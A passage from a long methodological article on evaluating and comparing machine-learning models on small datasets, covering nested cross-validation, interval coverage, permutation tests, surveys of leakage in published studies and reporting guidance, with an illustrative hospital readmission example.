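| Simulated data | Naive CV misses | Their scheme misses | Single split misses | Width, their scheme | Width, single split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 200 rows, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 13% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
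| 90 rows, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

*(Widths are multiples of the naive interval's width.)*

The scheme came much closer to the target than naive cross-validation did, and its intervals were narrower than those from a single split. However, it needs many more model fits, which *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) tries to speed up for one family of models.

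### Which intervals hold up

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far, with 13 interval methods on 19 regression and classification problems. They had no method of their own to promote. They usually drew 500 datasets for each combination of problem, model and sample size, and used 100,000 further rows to find the true error. Three approaches did best:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Recommended for | Setting | Fits |
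|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues' scheme | inner cross-validation against the left-out fold | up to 100 rows | 5 folds, 25 repeats | 625 |
| Conservative-Z | scores from two separate halves of the data | up to 100 rows | 25 halvings, 10 splits each | 510 |
| Conservative-Z, lighter version | scores from two separate halves of the data | larger tables | 10 halvings, 5 splits each | 105 |
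| Corrected t | spread over random splits, widened by Nadeau and Bengio's factor | larger tables | 25 splits, 90% for training | 25 |

Conservative-Z, also from Nadeau and Bengio, avoids the overlap problem by comparing halves of the data that share no rows. Its intervals tend to be too wide because a score from half the data varies more than a score from all of it.

A dataset of 200 rows falls between the sizes of 100 and 500 that the benchmark tested, so either recommendation is defensible. If the pipeline includes tuning, each fit in the last column becomes a complete hyperparameter search. With 50 settings and five inner folds, each search takes 251 fits, so the corrected t needs 25 × 251 = 6,275 fits and Bates and colleagues' scheme needs 156,875. At a hundredth of a second per fit, these take about one minute and 26 minutes, respectively.

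The good results exclude three regression problems, which Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left out of their main summary because every method did badly on them, partly due to extreme outliers. They didn't test AUC, they studied tuning only briefly, and even the best methods tended to do worse for models with more randomness in their fitting. Coverage was about the same whether the target was the fitted model's error or the algorithm's average error, so in practice the choice of target matters less than the overlap between folds.

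Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked intervals for AUC on about 1,800 real datasets. He ran five-fold cross-validation on half of each dataset and recorded whether the interval contained the AUC measured on the other half. Naive 95% intervals contained it only 55% of the time. In a second comparison with three repetitions, intervals with Nadeau and Bengio's correction contained it about 76% of the time. Intervals based on the standard deviation of the fold scores, without dividing it by $\sqrt{5}$, contained it about 87% of the time. Roth recommends this last option and calls it Conservative-Z, but it isn't the method of that name in the benchmark.

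Roth's percentages make all the intervals look worse than they are, because an AUC measured on half of the rows is about as noisy as the cross-validation score from the other half. Even an interval of exactly the right width would contain that AUC only about 83% of the time. Compared with 83%, the naive intervals are far too narrow, the corrected ones are somewhat too narrow, and Roth's preferred interval may be wider than necessary.

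### One split or repeated cross-validation

A single held-out split has advantages on a small dataset. The test patients play no part in training, so a simple binomial interval is valid, and it applies to the specific model the team tested. The team can also inspect plots, consult clinicians and revise its modelling choices, provided that nobody looks at the test patients' data.

Holding out a test set makes the estimate less precise. An 80/20 split tests the model on a fifth of the rows, so its confidence interval is about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, times as wide as one that treats all the rows as independent test cases. A larger training portion widens the interval further. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that intervals from a 90/10 split had good coverage, only about four percentage points below the target on average. But with 200 patients, such a split leaves 20 for the test, and the interval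 extends 19 percentage points either way.

Cross-validation tests every patient, and repeating it removes the luck of one particular division into folds. Simulations by Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating misclassification error*, show how much that helps. They drew 1,000 small datasets with five features and two heavily overlapping classes, and ran ten-fold cross-validation hundreds of times on each:

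| Rows | Typical error of one run | Noise from the division into folds | Typical error after averaging all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

*(Percentage points, calculated as square roots of the published mean squares.)*

Averaging hundreds of runs removed only about a tenth of the typical error. The rest comes from the small sample of people, and reshuffling the same people can't reduce it, so even a very stable average can be far from the model's true performance. Repetition is still worthwhile because it keeps the published score from depending on a random seed.

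A single split can give the wrong ranking of two algorithms even when the test set is large. Cawley and Talbot compared a Gaussian process classifier with kernel logistic regression on 100 random partitions of one benchmark dataset, each with 400 training rows and 4,900 test rows. The Gaussian process had the lower average error, 10.4% against 10.6%. It had the lower error on 64 partitions and the higher error on 36. A researcher with only one of those 36 partitions would have chosen the classifier that was worse on average.

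Cawley and Talbot report that the difference was not statistically significant, despite the 64-to-36 result across the 100 partitions. Treating the partitions as independent coin tosses would give p = 0.007, but they all reuse the same rows.

For a table of 200 rows, repeated cross-validation with a corrected confidence interval is better than a single train-test split if the whole pipeline can run automatically. The single split makes more sense if the pipeline includes human decisions that a program couldn't repeat.

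### Testing against shuffled labels

With very few rows, it may be unclear whether any of the models has learned anything. A permutation test addresses this directly:

1. Run the whole pipeline, including tuning and column selection, and record its cross-validated score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that the columns can no longer predict them.
3. Run the whole pipeline again on the shuffled data.
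4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 99 times.
5. Count the shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one, add one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

In *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024) recommend combining this test with repeated nested cross-validation for education research, where datasets are often small. In one example, they used 515 students' answers to a physics test to predict whether each student would get a particular question right. With the first 25 students, the scores were close to guessing and the p-value was above 10%. With 50 students, the classifier did almost as well as with all 515, so a small dataset can be enough to detect a strong signal.

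Steinert and colleagues make the common mistake of describing the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 3% means that shuffled data would produce a score at least this high 3% of the time. It doesn't mean the model has a 97% chance of working on new students. The test also can't detect a column that contains the answer, because shuffling breaks that column's link to the outcome along with the legitimate ones.

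A permutation test also doesn't show which model is best. All eight classifiers in the hospital study could easily score higher than they did on shuffled labels, because 73.5% is far above chance for 200 patients in two equal groups. The test takes about 100 times as much computation as one evaluation. The 50-setting nested search would need 125,500 fits, which would take 21 minutes at a hundredth of a second each.

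### How many patients would separate two models

Suppose one model is truly 2 points more accurate than another. Give each test patient a score of +1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. These scores have an average of $\delta = 0.02$. If the models disagree about a share $d$ of the patients, the variance of the scores is $d - \delta^2$. To detect the gap with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

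$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

test patients. At an accuracy of about 75%, $d$ is 7.5% if the correlation between the models' mistakes is 0.8, and 15% if it is 0.6. For a correlation of 0.8, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.0746 / 0.0004, or about 1,460 patients. Other cases follow in the same way:

| True gap | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.6 | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
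| 2 points | 1,460 | 2,940 | 7,350 |
| 3 points | 650 | 1,300 | 3,260 |
| 5 points | 230 | 460 | 1,170 |

These numbers apply to a single planned comparison of two fitted models on independent patients, and they exclude the training data. Comparing every pair of eight classifiers takes 28 tests, and a standard correction for that many roughly doubles the number of test patients needed. Comparing the algorithms rather than two fitted models takes still more data, because the result also varies with the training sample.

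With 200 test patients, the smallest gap detectable with 80% probability is 5.3 points if the correlation is 0.8, and 7.5 points if it is 0.6. The chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points is between 11% and 18%. A significant result would also overstate that gap, because even with a correlation of 0.8 it requires an observed lead of at least 3.8 points, nearly twice the true gap.

If a team can't separate its best models, it loses little by choosing the simplest or cheapest. Cawley and Talbot argue that if the gap between two algorithms is smaller than the variation from sampling, collecting more data would probably improve the predictions more than finding the better algorithm.

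## How common inflated results are in published studies

Reviewers have read applied machine-learning papers one field at a time and looked for visible faults, each using their own definition of a fault. Kapoor and Narayanan collect such reviews in a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The May 2024 version has 41 entries from 30 fields, which together found errors in 648 papers. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of papers from many fields, rerun all the analyses correctly and counted how many scores fell.

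That total doesn't give a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan list only publications that report failures, which excludes any review that found none. Seven of the 41 entries each cover only one paper, while one review of research on law accounts for 156 papers, almost a quarter of the total. Only 20 entries give both the number of papers examined and the number with errors. In those entries, the affected share ranges from 15% in a neuroimaging review (18 of 122) to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging (17 of 17) and family relations (15 of 15).

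Some of the 648 papers may contain no error. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is the source for 48 of them, which are listed as having selected features on the training and test data together. But in the review, those 48 papers had either a possible bias in validation or a description too unclear to judge, so they would include any study that was done correctly but described badly.

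### Reviews that give a rate

Christodoulou and colleagues searched for medical papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. They excluded images and other data with very many features, so their 71 papers resemble the invented hospital study, though the median sample was larger, at 1,250 patients. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) covers machine-learning models from all medical specialties. *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models* (Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues) covers 64 papers from three leading political science journals. One of the newest reviews, *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026), covers 40 studies of patients with a tear in the body's main artery.

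| Reviewers | Sample | Published | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouwmeester and colleagues, clinical prediction | 71 papers | by 2012 | no separate test data | 38% |
| Poldrack and colleagues, neuropsychiatry | 100 papers | by 2020 | no separate test data, or preprocessing on all rows | 53% |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 71 papers | 2016–2017 | unclear or possibly biased validation | 68% |
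| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 152 models | 2018–2019 | analyses at high risk of bias | 87% |
| Arnold and colleagues | 64 papers | 2016–2021 | no account of how the authors tuned | 77% |
| *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* | 40 papers | by 2026 | feature selection or imputation before the split | 62.5% |

*(The first two rows come from the Princeton list.)*

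None of these percentages measures the share of inflated results, and averaging them would be wrong. A model can be at high risk of bias because the study had too few patients or handled missing values badly. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of appendicitis models, notes that most of the problems behind the 87% were in the analysis. But a poor analysis doesn't always inflate the score. The 62.5% for aortic dissection combines feature selection, which can inflate a score badly, with imputation, which often changes it very little.

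Papers with no validation at all were a minority in Christodoulou and colleagues' sample:

| Validation method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One random split | 29 | 41% |
| Cross-validation or other resampling | 25 | 35% |
| External validation, usually on later patients | 7 | 10% |
| None | 7 | 10% |
| Different methods for different algorithms | 3 | 4% |

The usual problem was that researchers had tuned models or selected variables on all the data, or hadn't said whether they had. For the most common algorithms, at least half of the papers left the choice of hyperparameters unclear. Testing on outside data is still uncommon in some fields; only three of the ten studies in the appendicitis review reported it.

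Political scientists were no clearer about tuning. Of the 64 papers Arnold and colleagues reviewed, 13 reported both the final hyperparameter values and the search for them, 15 reported only the values, two described only the search and 34 gave neither. Arnold and colleagues stress that they measured reporting and not correctness. They also did not check replication code, which may contain the missing settings.

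To show why the omission matters, they trained four classifiers to find reports of electoral violence in tweets from three countries. On the Ghanaian tweets, a neural network at default settings had an F1 of 0.63 and an SVM had 0.38. After tuning, the SVM had 0.73 and the neural network 0.60. Tuning raised the score in nine of the 12 combinations of classifier and country and lowered it in three, with the largest drop, from 0.40 to 0.16, for a random forest. Readers therefore can't interpret a ranking of models without knowing which ones were tuned.

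### Whether flawed studies report higher scores

If bad validation inflates results, papers with bad validation should report better results. Christodoulou and colleagues tested this on 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. They checked each comparison for five warning signs, including unclear validation and different predictors for the two kinds of model, and rated it low risk if it had none.

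They measured the gap between machine learning and logistic regression in logit(AUC), the logarithm of AUC/(1 − AUC), because AUC can't exceed 1. The average gap was 0.00 in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias and 0.34 in favor of machine learning in the other 137. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, a gap of 0.34 means the machine-learning model has an AUC of 0.81.

This is good evidence that some published advantages of machine learning come from poor methods, but it doesn't prove that the two approaches perform equally well. The 95% interval for the low-risk comparisons runs from −0.18 to 0.18, which allows a true difference of about three points of AUC in either direction. Papers with warning signs may also have differed in other ways, for example by studying problems where flexible models do help.

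The review *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (July 2026) scored 19 papers for leakage. The five papers with low leakage scores reported an average accuracy of 80.2%, and the 14 with high scores reported an average of 95.5%. The gap of 15 points has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24 points. The review goes too far in treating the whole gap as inflation, because the papers may have used datasets of different difficulty. Leakage scores also depend partly on judgement, and a reviewer who sees an accuracy of 99% may search harder for a leak. Rerunning each pipeline on its own data without the leakage would avoid both problems.

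Agreement between papers is also weak evidence if they use the same dataset. According to *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), dozens of studies that predict heart disease from one US health survey report an AUC close to 0.89. The paper attributes this figure to columns that give away the outcome. Every team that keeps those columns will get a similar score, so later papers add almost no evidence to the first.

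### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Vabalas and colleagues simulated faulty validation after noticing that smaller machine-learning studies of autism tended to report higher accuracy. They searched the literature up to April 18, 2019 for studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people, and kept the 55 that predicted two classes and reported accuracy. The median study had 80 participants. The correlation between the logarithm of sample size and reported accuracy was −0.70, so sample size accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy.

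The pattern held in the 41 brain-imaging studies (−0.64) and in nine studies of other kinds (−0.90). It was similar in the five motion-tracking studies (−0.61), but five is too few to be informative. Two earlier surveys of brain imaging had found the same pattern. In one, it appeared in studies of six disorders, including schizophrenia, depression and Alzheimer's disease.

The negative correlation is suspicious because more training data should make a model better. Vabalas and colleagues concluded that small samples bias models towards overoptimistic results, and their simulations show that faulty validation could produce this pattern. At least two other mechanisms would also produce it.

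One cause of inflated results is that researchers and journals publish lucky ones. Suppose ten teams each test a model with a true accuracy of 70% on 40 people, and only the best result is published. Even if every team validates its model perfectly, the published accuracy will average 81%. With 400 people per team, it will average 73.5%, because measured accuracy varies less by chance in larger samples.

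The small studies may also have had an easier task. A team that recruits 40 people at one clinic, with one scanner and strict criteria, gets a more uniform group than a project that pools scans from 20 hospitals. The team may also measure each person more carefully. Vabalas and colleagues report that one participant in their own autism research can take up to four hours of an experimenter's time. High accuracy in such a study could be real but apply only to people like those at the clinic.

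Three checks would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Rerun on the same people with correct validation | Test on many new people from the same clinic | Test on people from other clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty validation | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Publication of lucky results | no change | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| More uniform samples | no change | no change | accuracy falls |

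An easier check would be to group the 55 studies by validation method. If the correlation disappeared among the studies that kept their test data separate, faulty validation would be the most likely cause. Vabalas and colleagues grouped the studies by year and by type of data, but neither grouping can show whether faulty validation caused the correlation.

Other evidence supports more than one explanation. Scores in the rebuilt preterm birth studies fell sharply on the same recordings once the validation was corrected. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that many teams had selected features using all their data. It also cites accuracies of up to 95% in small psychiatric imaging studies and 60–65% in large ones on the same diagnostic question. All three explanations could contribute to this gap.

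Other evidence points to selective reporting. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUC values from abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the thresholds above which researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent". A uniform sample or an accidental leak should not make 0.80 more common than 0.79. White and colleagues attribute the excess to "hacking", in which researchers rework an analysis until the score passes the target.

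The excess shows that some selection happens, but not how much it adds to a typical score. Moving an AUC from 0.79 to 0.80 is a small exaggeration, though the same selection could add far more on 40 patients than on 4,000. Faulty validation probably explains part of the autism pattern, but the correlation alone can't show how much.

### Prediction papers in bulk

Reviews of older papers may understate the problem today, because software has made it quick to turn a public table into a publication. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 published prediction models built on two public tables from Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither table has documentation of when, where, why or how the data were collected. There was evidence of clinical use for three of the models, a medical-device patent cited one, and 86 review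 articles cited the papers.

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for hospital records. Basic checks would have raised doubts about the data. If the patients are invented, deleting the duplicates wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect nested cross-validation would only measure how well a model predicts invented data.

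Popularity has helped keep the tables in use. When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, criticised one paper, an author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the criticised paper because its authors couldn't establish where the data came from. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral student. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that the stroke table was still online late that month. Researchers who used it in a new preprint had defended their choice because the table was widely adopted.

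Similar cases have appeared in studies that use images. More than a dozen papers since 2023 have claimed to predict blood type from fingerprints, but they seem to rely on images that came with no blood type information, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026).

Papers that use genuine health data can be mass-produced too. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted publications that named any of 36 large health datasets in the title or abstract. Nine datasets had far more papers than forecast from earlier trends. Together they had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the forecast. Genomics publications, the comparison group, grew only 1.4-fold over the same period.

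Titles also became more formulaic. Among papers using one US database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. Spick and colleagues see signs of paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale. But fast growth isn't evidence that any particular paper is wrong, and the count includes papers that don't build a prediction model.

The most relevant study of individual papers examines associations rather than predictions. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each linked one factor to one health condition using data from the US survey NHANES. About four such papers a year appeared up to 2021, but 190 appeared between January and early October 2024.

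Of these papers, 28 linked some factor to depression, and each reported a statistically significant result. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for multiple testing across the 28 papers, only 13 results remained significant. They also found that 10 of 14 papers on one blood index used only some of the available survey years, often without giving a reason.

If 100 teams model the same table and the highest accuracies are the easiest to publish, the published results have a selection bias like that in a hyperparameter search. However, the attempts are spread over many teams, and no single paper shows how many there were. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers have responded by no longer considering studies based on NHANES alone without additional research.

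### 484 outcomes from one survey

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) reported every result from one dataset, a survey that has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. They tried to use data collected between birth and age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions, health and household income.

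They had over 15,000 features for 2,121 families and ran the whole search for each outcome inside nested cross-validation. The search combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting between one and 50 features, and 17 kinds of model, for up to 340 pipelines. They tried each kind of model with its default settings and up to 63 random ones, training up to 15,160 models per outcome.

Cantrell and colleagues also set aside the other half of the families. They plan to run the finished procedure on that half once, after peer review.

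The median $R^2$ was 0.03, where 0 means no better than predicting the average. $R^2$ was zero or below for 31% of the outcomes. The most predictable outcome was whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, at 0.63, followed by the child's height at 0.62. Household income reached 0.53.

These low scores don't show how inflated other studies' results are, because predicting a teenager's life six years ahead is probably harder than detecting a disease a patient already has. Cantrell and colleagues also didn't publish the flat cross-validation scores for comparison. They used standard tools and left out newer ones such as TabPFN, but their automatic search did about as well as the winners of an earlier competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes from the same survey.

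The complex search rarely did much better than a simple model. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning pipeline with a regression on the single feature most strongly related to the outcome. The median gain in $R^2$ was 0.01, and the simple regression did better for 31% of the outcomes. The simple regression was among the candidates, but the pipeline that scored best on the inner folds sometimes did worse than it on the outer fold.

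Even the large gains could be misleading as evidence for machine learning. For interviewer-measured height at 15, the winning pipeline reached an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression on the child's sex, the best single feature. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine to that regression also raised its $R^2$ to 0.62.

Among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, the median $R^2$ was 0.35. If separate teams had each studied one outcome and journals had published only the results for that tenth, readers would have concluded that life outcomes are fairly predictable, even though every score was correct.

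## How to run and report a small comparison

Researchers disagree about which fault inflates performance estimates most in small comparisons, but their remedies can be used together. A team can apply all of them to a 200-row dataset in about a day, spending more of that time on decisions than on computing.

### Decisions before the first model

The first step is to write the research question as one sentence that names the population, the moment of prediction and the main comparison. The hospital team could ask, "For patients leaving this hospital, does tuned gradient boosting predict readmission more accurately than tuned logistic regression, using only what staff know on the day of discharge?" This question rules out columns that staff fill in later and commits the team to one planned comparison instead of 28.

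The next step is to clean the table by deleting exact copies, looking for near-copies, checking whether merged files share a source, and removing every column whose values would not be known at the time of prediction. No later step can correct for duplicated data or for columns that would be unavailable at prediction time.

The claim also determines which rows must stay together when the team splits the data:

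| The model will make predictions for | How to split |
|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospital | Keep all rows from one patient in one fold |
| Next year's patients | Train on earlier patients, test on later ones |
| Patients at another hospital | Leave out one whole hospital at a time |
| Later visits by patients already in the data | Train on each patient's earlier visits, test on later ones |

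Sample size then means the number of independent units, not the number of rows. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for $N$ rows with $m$ rows per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between rows from the same person:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If 30 people provide 600 brain recordings, and recordings from the same person have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the data carry about as much information as 48 independent recordings. Since $\rho$ is rarely known, the recommendation is to plan around the 30 people.

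### The pipeline and the search

Every step that learns from the data should go inside the pipeline, so that the software refits it on each training portion. Converting pounds to kilograms can happen before the split because the conversion doesn't depend on the sample. Baygin and colleagues warn that having a software default doesn't make a step fixed. Choosing a probability threshold, balancing the classes and deciding when to stop training belong inside the pipeline too.

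Write down the search space for each model before running anything. A reasonable starting point is to try the same number of hyperparameter settings for every model, including its default, though a model with only six possible settings needs only six. Take the ranges from the model's developers or a public benchmark, and include nonlinear terms in the search for logistic regression.

The comparison needs at least one tuned simple model and one trivial rule, such as always predicting the more common outcome. Wright and colleagues note that random forests require little tuning, so one is easy to add.

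If each fit is slow, it is better to try fewer hyperparameter combinations than to choose and score a model on the same data. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, five hyperparameters with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and nested cross-validation with ten outer and five inner folds takes 51,210 fits. Trying 100 random combinations instead takes 5,010 fits. Using three inner folds instead of five cuts the number of fits by about 40%, but makes the choice of settings noisier.

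Finally, researchers should choose the selection metric, preferably log loss, and the rule for picking the final model before computing any scores. The rule should cover ties, for example by preferring the simpler model.

### Running the comparison

One run of repeated nested cross-validation can supply all the figures a paper needs:

```text
fix the claim, models, settings, metric and decision rule
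delete duplicates and columns unknown at prediction time

for each of 10 repeats:
    divide the patients into 5 outer folds, using a recorded seed
    for each outer fold:
        test  = patients in this fold
        train = all other patients
        divide train into 5 inner folds, the same for every model
        for each model:
            score every setting of the whole pipeline on the inner folds
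            fit the default setting on train; save its predictions for test
            fit the best setting on train; save its predictions for test
        winner = model and setting with the best inner score of all
        save the winner's predictions for test as "selected"

report default, tuned and selected scores, and differences by fold

repeat the search on all patients, refit the winner and install it
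```

Comparing the "default" and "tuned" predictions shows how tuning changed each model's performance. The "selected" predictions estimate the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice between models. Each fold contains the same patients for every model, so the team can calculate differences fold by fold and use the corrected t-test.

With eight models and 50 settings each, the run takes 100,800 fits and the final search takes another 2,001, which is about 17 minutes at a hundredth of a second per fit. Before looking at the real scores, the team should run the program once on shuffled outcomes. Accuracy far above chance would suggest a leak in the code.

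Researchers disagree about whether the inner loops are necessary. Barnard considers nested cross-validation necessary for trustworthy results on small scientific tables, while Wainer and Cawley consider it excessive for choosing a model. A team that agrees with Wainer and Cawley can tune all models equally with flat cross-validation, keep the best one and correct its score with the bootstrap method of Tsamardinos and colleagues. Baygin and colleagues also see little need for nesting if the team fixed the whole pipeline in advance or has a large test set that it uses once.

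### Which design suits which size

The margins below are half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points, for an accuracy of 75% on independent rows:

| Independent rows | Suggested design | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Repeated nested cross-validation, with two or three simple models and small searches | A test set of 20 rows has a margin of 19 points; using all 100 rows brings it to about 8.5 | Baygin and colleagues on repeated folds; Varma and Simon on nesting |
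| About 1,000 | Repeated nested cross-validation, or flat cross-validation with a bootstrap correction | A test set of 200 rows has a margin of 6 points; using all rows brings it to about 2.7 | Baygin and colleagues on nesting; Tsamardinos and colleagues on the correction |
| About 10,000 | Choose by flat cross-validation on 8,000 rows, then score the winner once on the other 2,000 | The test set has a margin of 1.9 points, and flat and nested choices agree more often on large tables | Baygin and colleagues on large test sets; Wainer and Cawley on agreement |

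The margins for 100 and 1,000 rows are too narrow under cross-validation because they ignore the overlap between training sets. Estimates are also less precise when the outcome is rare. If only 20 of 120 patients have the disease, a 15% test set contains about three of them, and one more missed case lowers sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) by about 33 percentage points.

### The 200-patient study again

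The hospital team originally claimed that gradient boosting predicts readmission with 84% accuracy and outperforms logistic regression. Suppose it now follows the procedure above, with the column selection inside the pipeline and up to 50 settings for every classifier. The corrected figures are invented, like the original ones, but their sizes are plausible given the biases that researchers have measured:

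| Classifier | Original accuracy | Settings tried originally | Corrected, default | Corrected, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 84.0% | 50 | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Random forest | 82.0% | 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.0% | 1 | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 79.5% | 1 | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| Logistic regression | 78.0% | 1 | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 77.0% | 1 | 73.0% | 74.0% |
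| Naive Bayes | 76.5% | 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Decision tree | 73.5% | 1 | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Best of all, chosen in the inner loop | – | – | – | 76.5% |

*(Illustrative figures.)*

Gradient boosting's score falls by 6.5 points, because the leak and the luck in picking the best of 50 settings had both inflated it. Logistic regression's score falls by only one point, because removing the leak lowers it by 2.5 points but tuning raises it by 1.5. Gradient boosting's lead over logistic regression shrinks from six points to half a point.

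If the differences between the two models across the 50 outer folds have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the corrected standard error is 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the lead then runs from about −5 to 6 points. The new abstract could read:

> We tuned eight classifiers on data from 200 patients and selected the best. We estimate the accuracy of this procedure at 76.5% (approximate 95% interval 70% to 83%). We found no clear difference between gradient boosting and logistic regression (0.5 points, −5 to 6).

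The headline figure is 76.5% rather than the random forest's 78.0%, because picking the best-scoring model after seeing the results would reintroduce selection bias. If the team had chosen logistic regression in advance, it could report 77.0%.

The new abstract is less exciting but more useful, because another hospital can learn from it roughly what accuracy to expect from the same procedure on similar patients, and that a simple model may do just as well.

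### What the paper should contain

A reader should be able to reconstruct every choice that the scores could have influenced. The paper or its supplement should therefore include:

- every model the team tried, including abandoned ones and runs that crashed;
- the search space for each model, the number of settings and the search method;
- the metric that chose the settings, and the rule for choosing the final model;
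- the number of rows, people and outcome events in each part of the data;
- the unit of splitting, the number of folds and repeats, and the random seeds;
- each model's score in every outer fold, at default and tuned settings;
- intervals for the main score and for the main difference between models;
- the code, software versions and, where privacy allows, the data and left-out predictions.

Saved predictions let others recalculate any score, which matters because two valid ways of combining folds can give different scores. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, one fold has 10 rows and an accuracy of 90%, and another has 90 rows and an accuracy of 80%. The average over folds is 85%, but the accuracy over all rows is 81%. If the paper interprets the selected columns, it should also report how often each column was selected across the folds, since Barnard stresses that small samples often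 yield unstable selections.

A methods section can't replace the code. *REFORMS* cites a study in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and failed for 93 of them. Promises to share materials later are also unreliable. In another study it cites, researchers couldn't obtain the data for 93% of 1,792 papers that promised it on request.

Some teams can't tune or nest, perhaps because a fit takes days or the original data are gone. They can still describe the result accurately:

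| What the team did | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Tuned nothing | "We ran every model at the default settings of [software and version]. Tuning could change the ranking." |
| Tuned only one model | "We tried 50 settings of gradient boosting and one of each other model. Part of its lead may come from this difference." |
| Chose and scored by the same cross-validation | "We report the best of 50 cross-validation scores from the same data. This score probably overstates accuracy on new patients." |
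| Chose the winner on the test set | "We compared eight models on the test set and report the highest score. We had no further data to score the winner independently." |

If the team used the test patients' outcomes when choosing the columns, it should rerun the analysis. A caveat in the report is not enough, because the size of the error is unknown and may be large.

### A guide and a benchmark from 2026

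The October 2026 guide by Baygin and colleagues is particularly good on the unit of splitting and on which data may inform each step. Its checklist pairs each of 14 items with a warning sign for reviewers, such as "10-fold CV" with no mention of what the folds contain. It also includes a sample methods paragraph and example code that stops with an error if one person's rows end up on both sides of a split.

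The guide is weaker on comparisons between models. It covers paired splits and the corrected t-test, but its checklist has no item on tuned baselines or equal search budgets. A paper could satisfy all 14 items and still compare a heavily tuned favoured model with an untuned baseline. The table of recommended designs also lists nested cross-validation only for datasets with at least 100 independent units, although the text recommends it for small datasets.

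Baygin and colleagues fixed the results of seven of their eight scenarios in advance, so these scenarios illustrate how a fault works but are not evidence of how large its effect usually is. In one scenario, scaling the columns before splitting the data inflates accuracy by 5.8 points, whereas Sharma found practically no effect on AUC in experiments on eight tables.

*MS-MLB* (Simson, Dutta and Bui, August 2026) follows most of the guide's recommendations. It compares eight models, including a tuned logistic regression, that use gene activity in blood to distinguish 99 people with multiple sclerosis from 45 healthy people. Imputation, scaling, gene selection and oversampling are all inside the pipeline. The study uses nested cross-validation on 115 people and sets aside the other 29 as a test set.

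They then ranked the models on those 29 people, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines six measures, and put the winner in the abstract. The paper gives both kinds of score for four of the models:

| Model | Nested score | Test score | Test rank, of 8 | Correct, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | – | 93.83 | 1 | 26 |
| Neural network | 76.17 | 91.24 | 2 | 25 |
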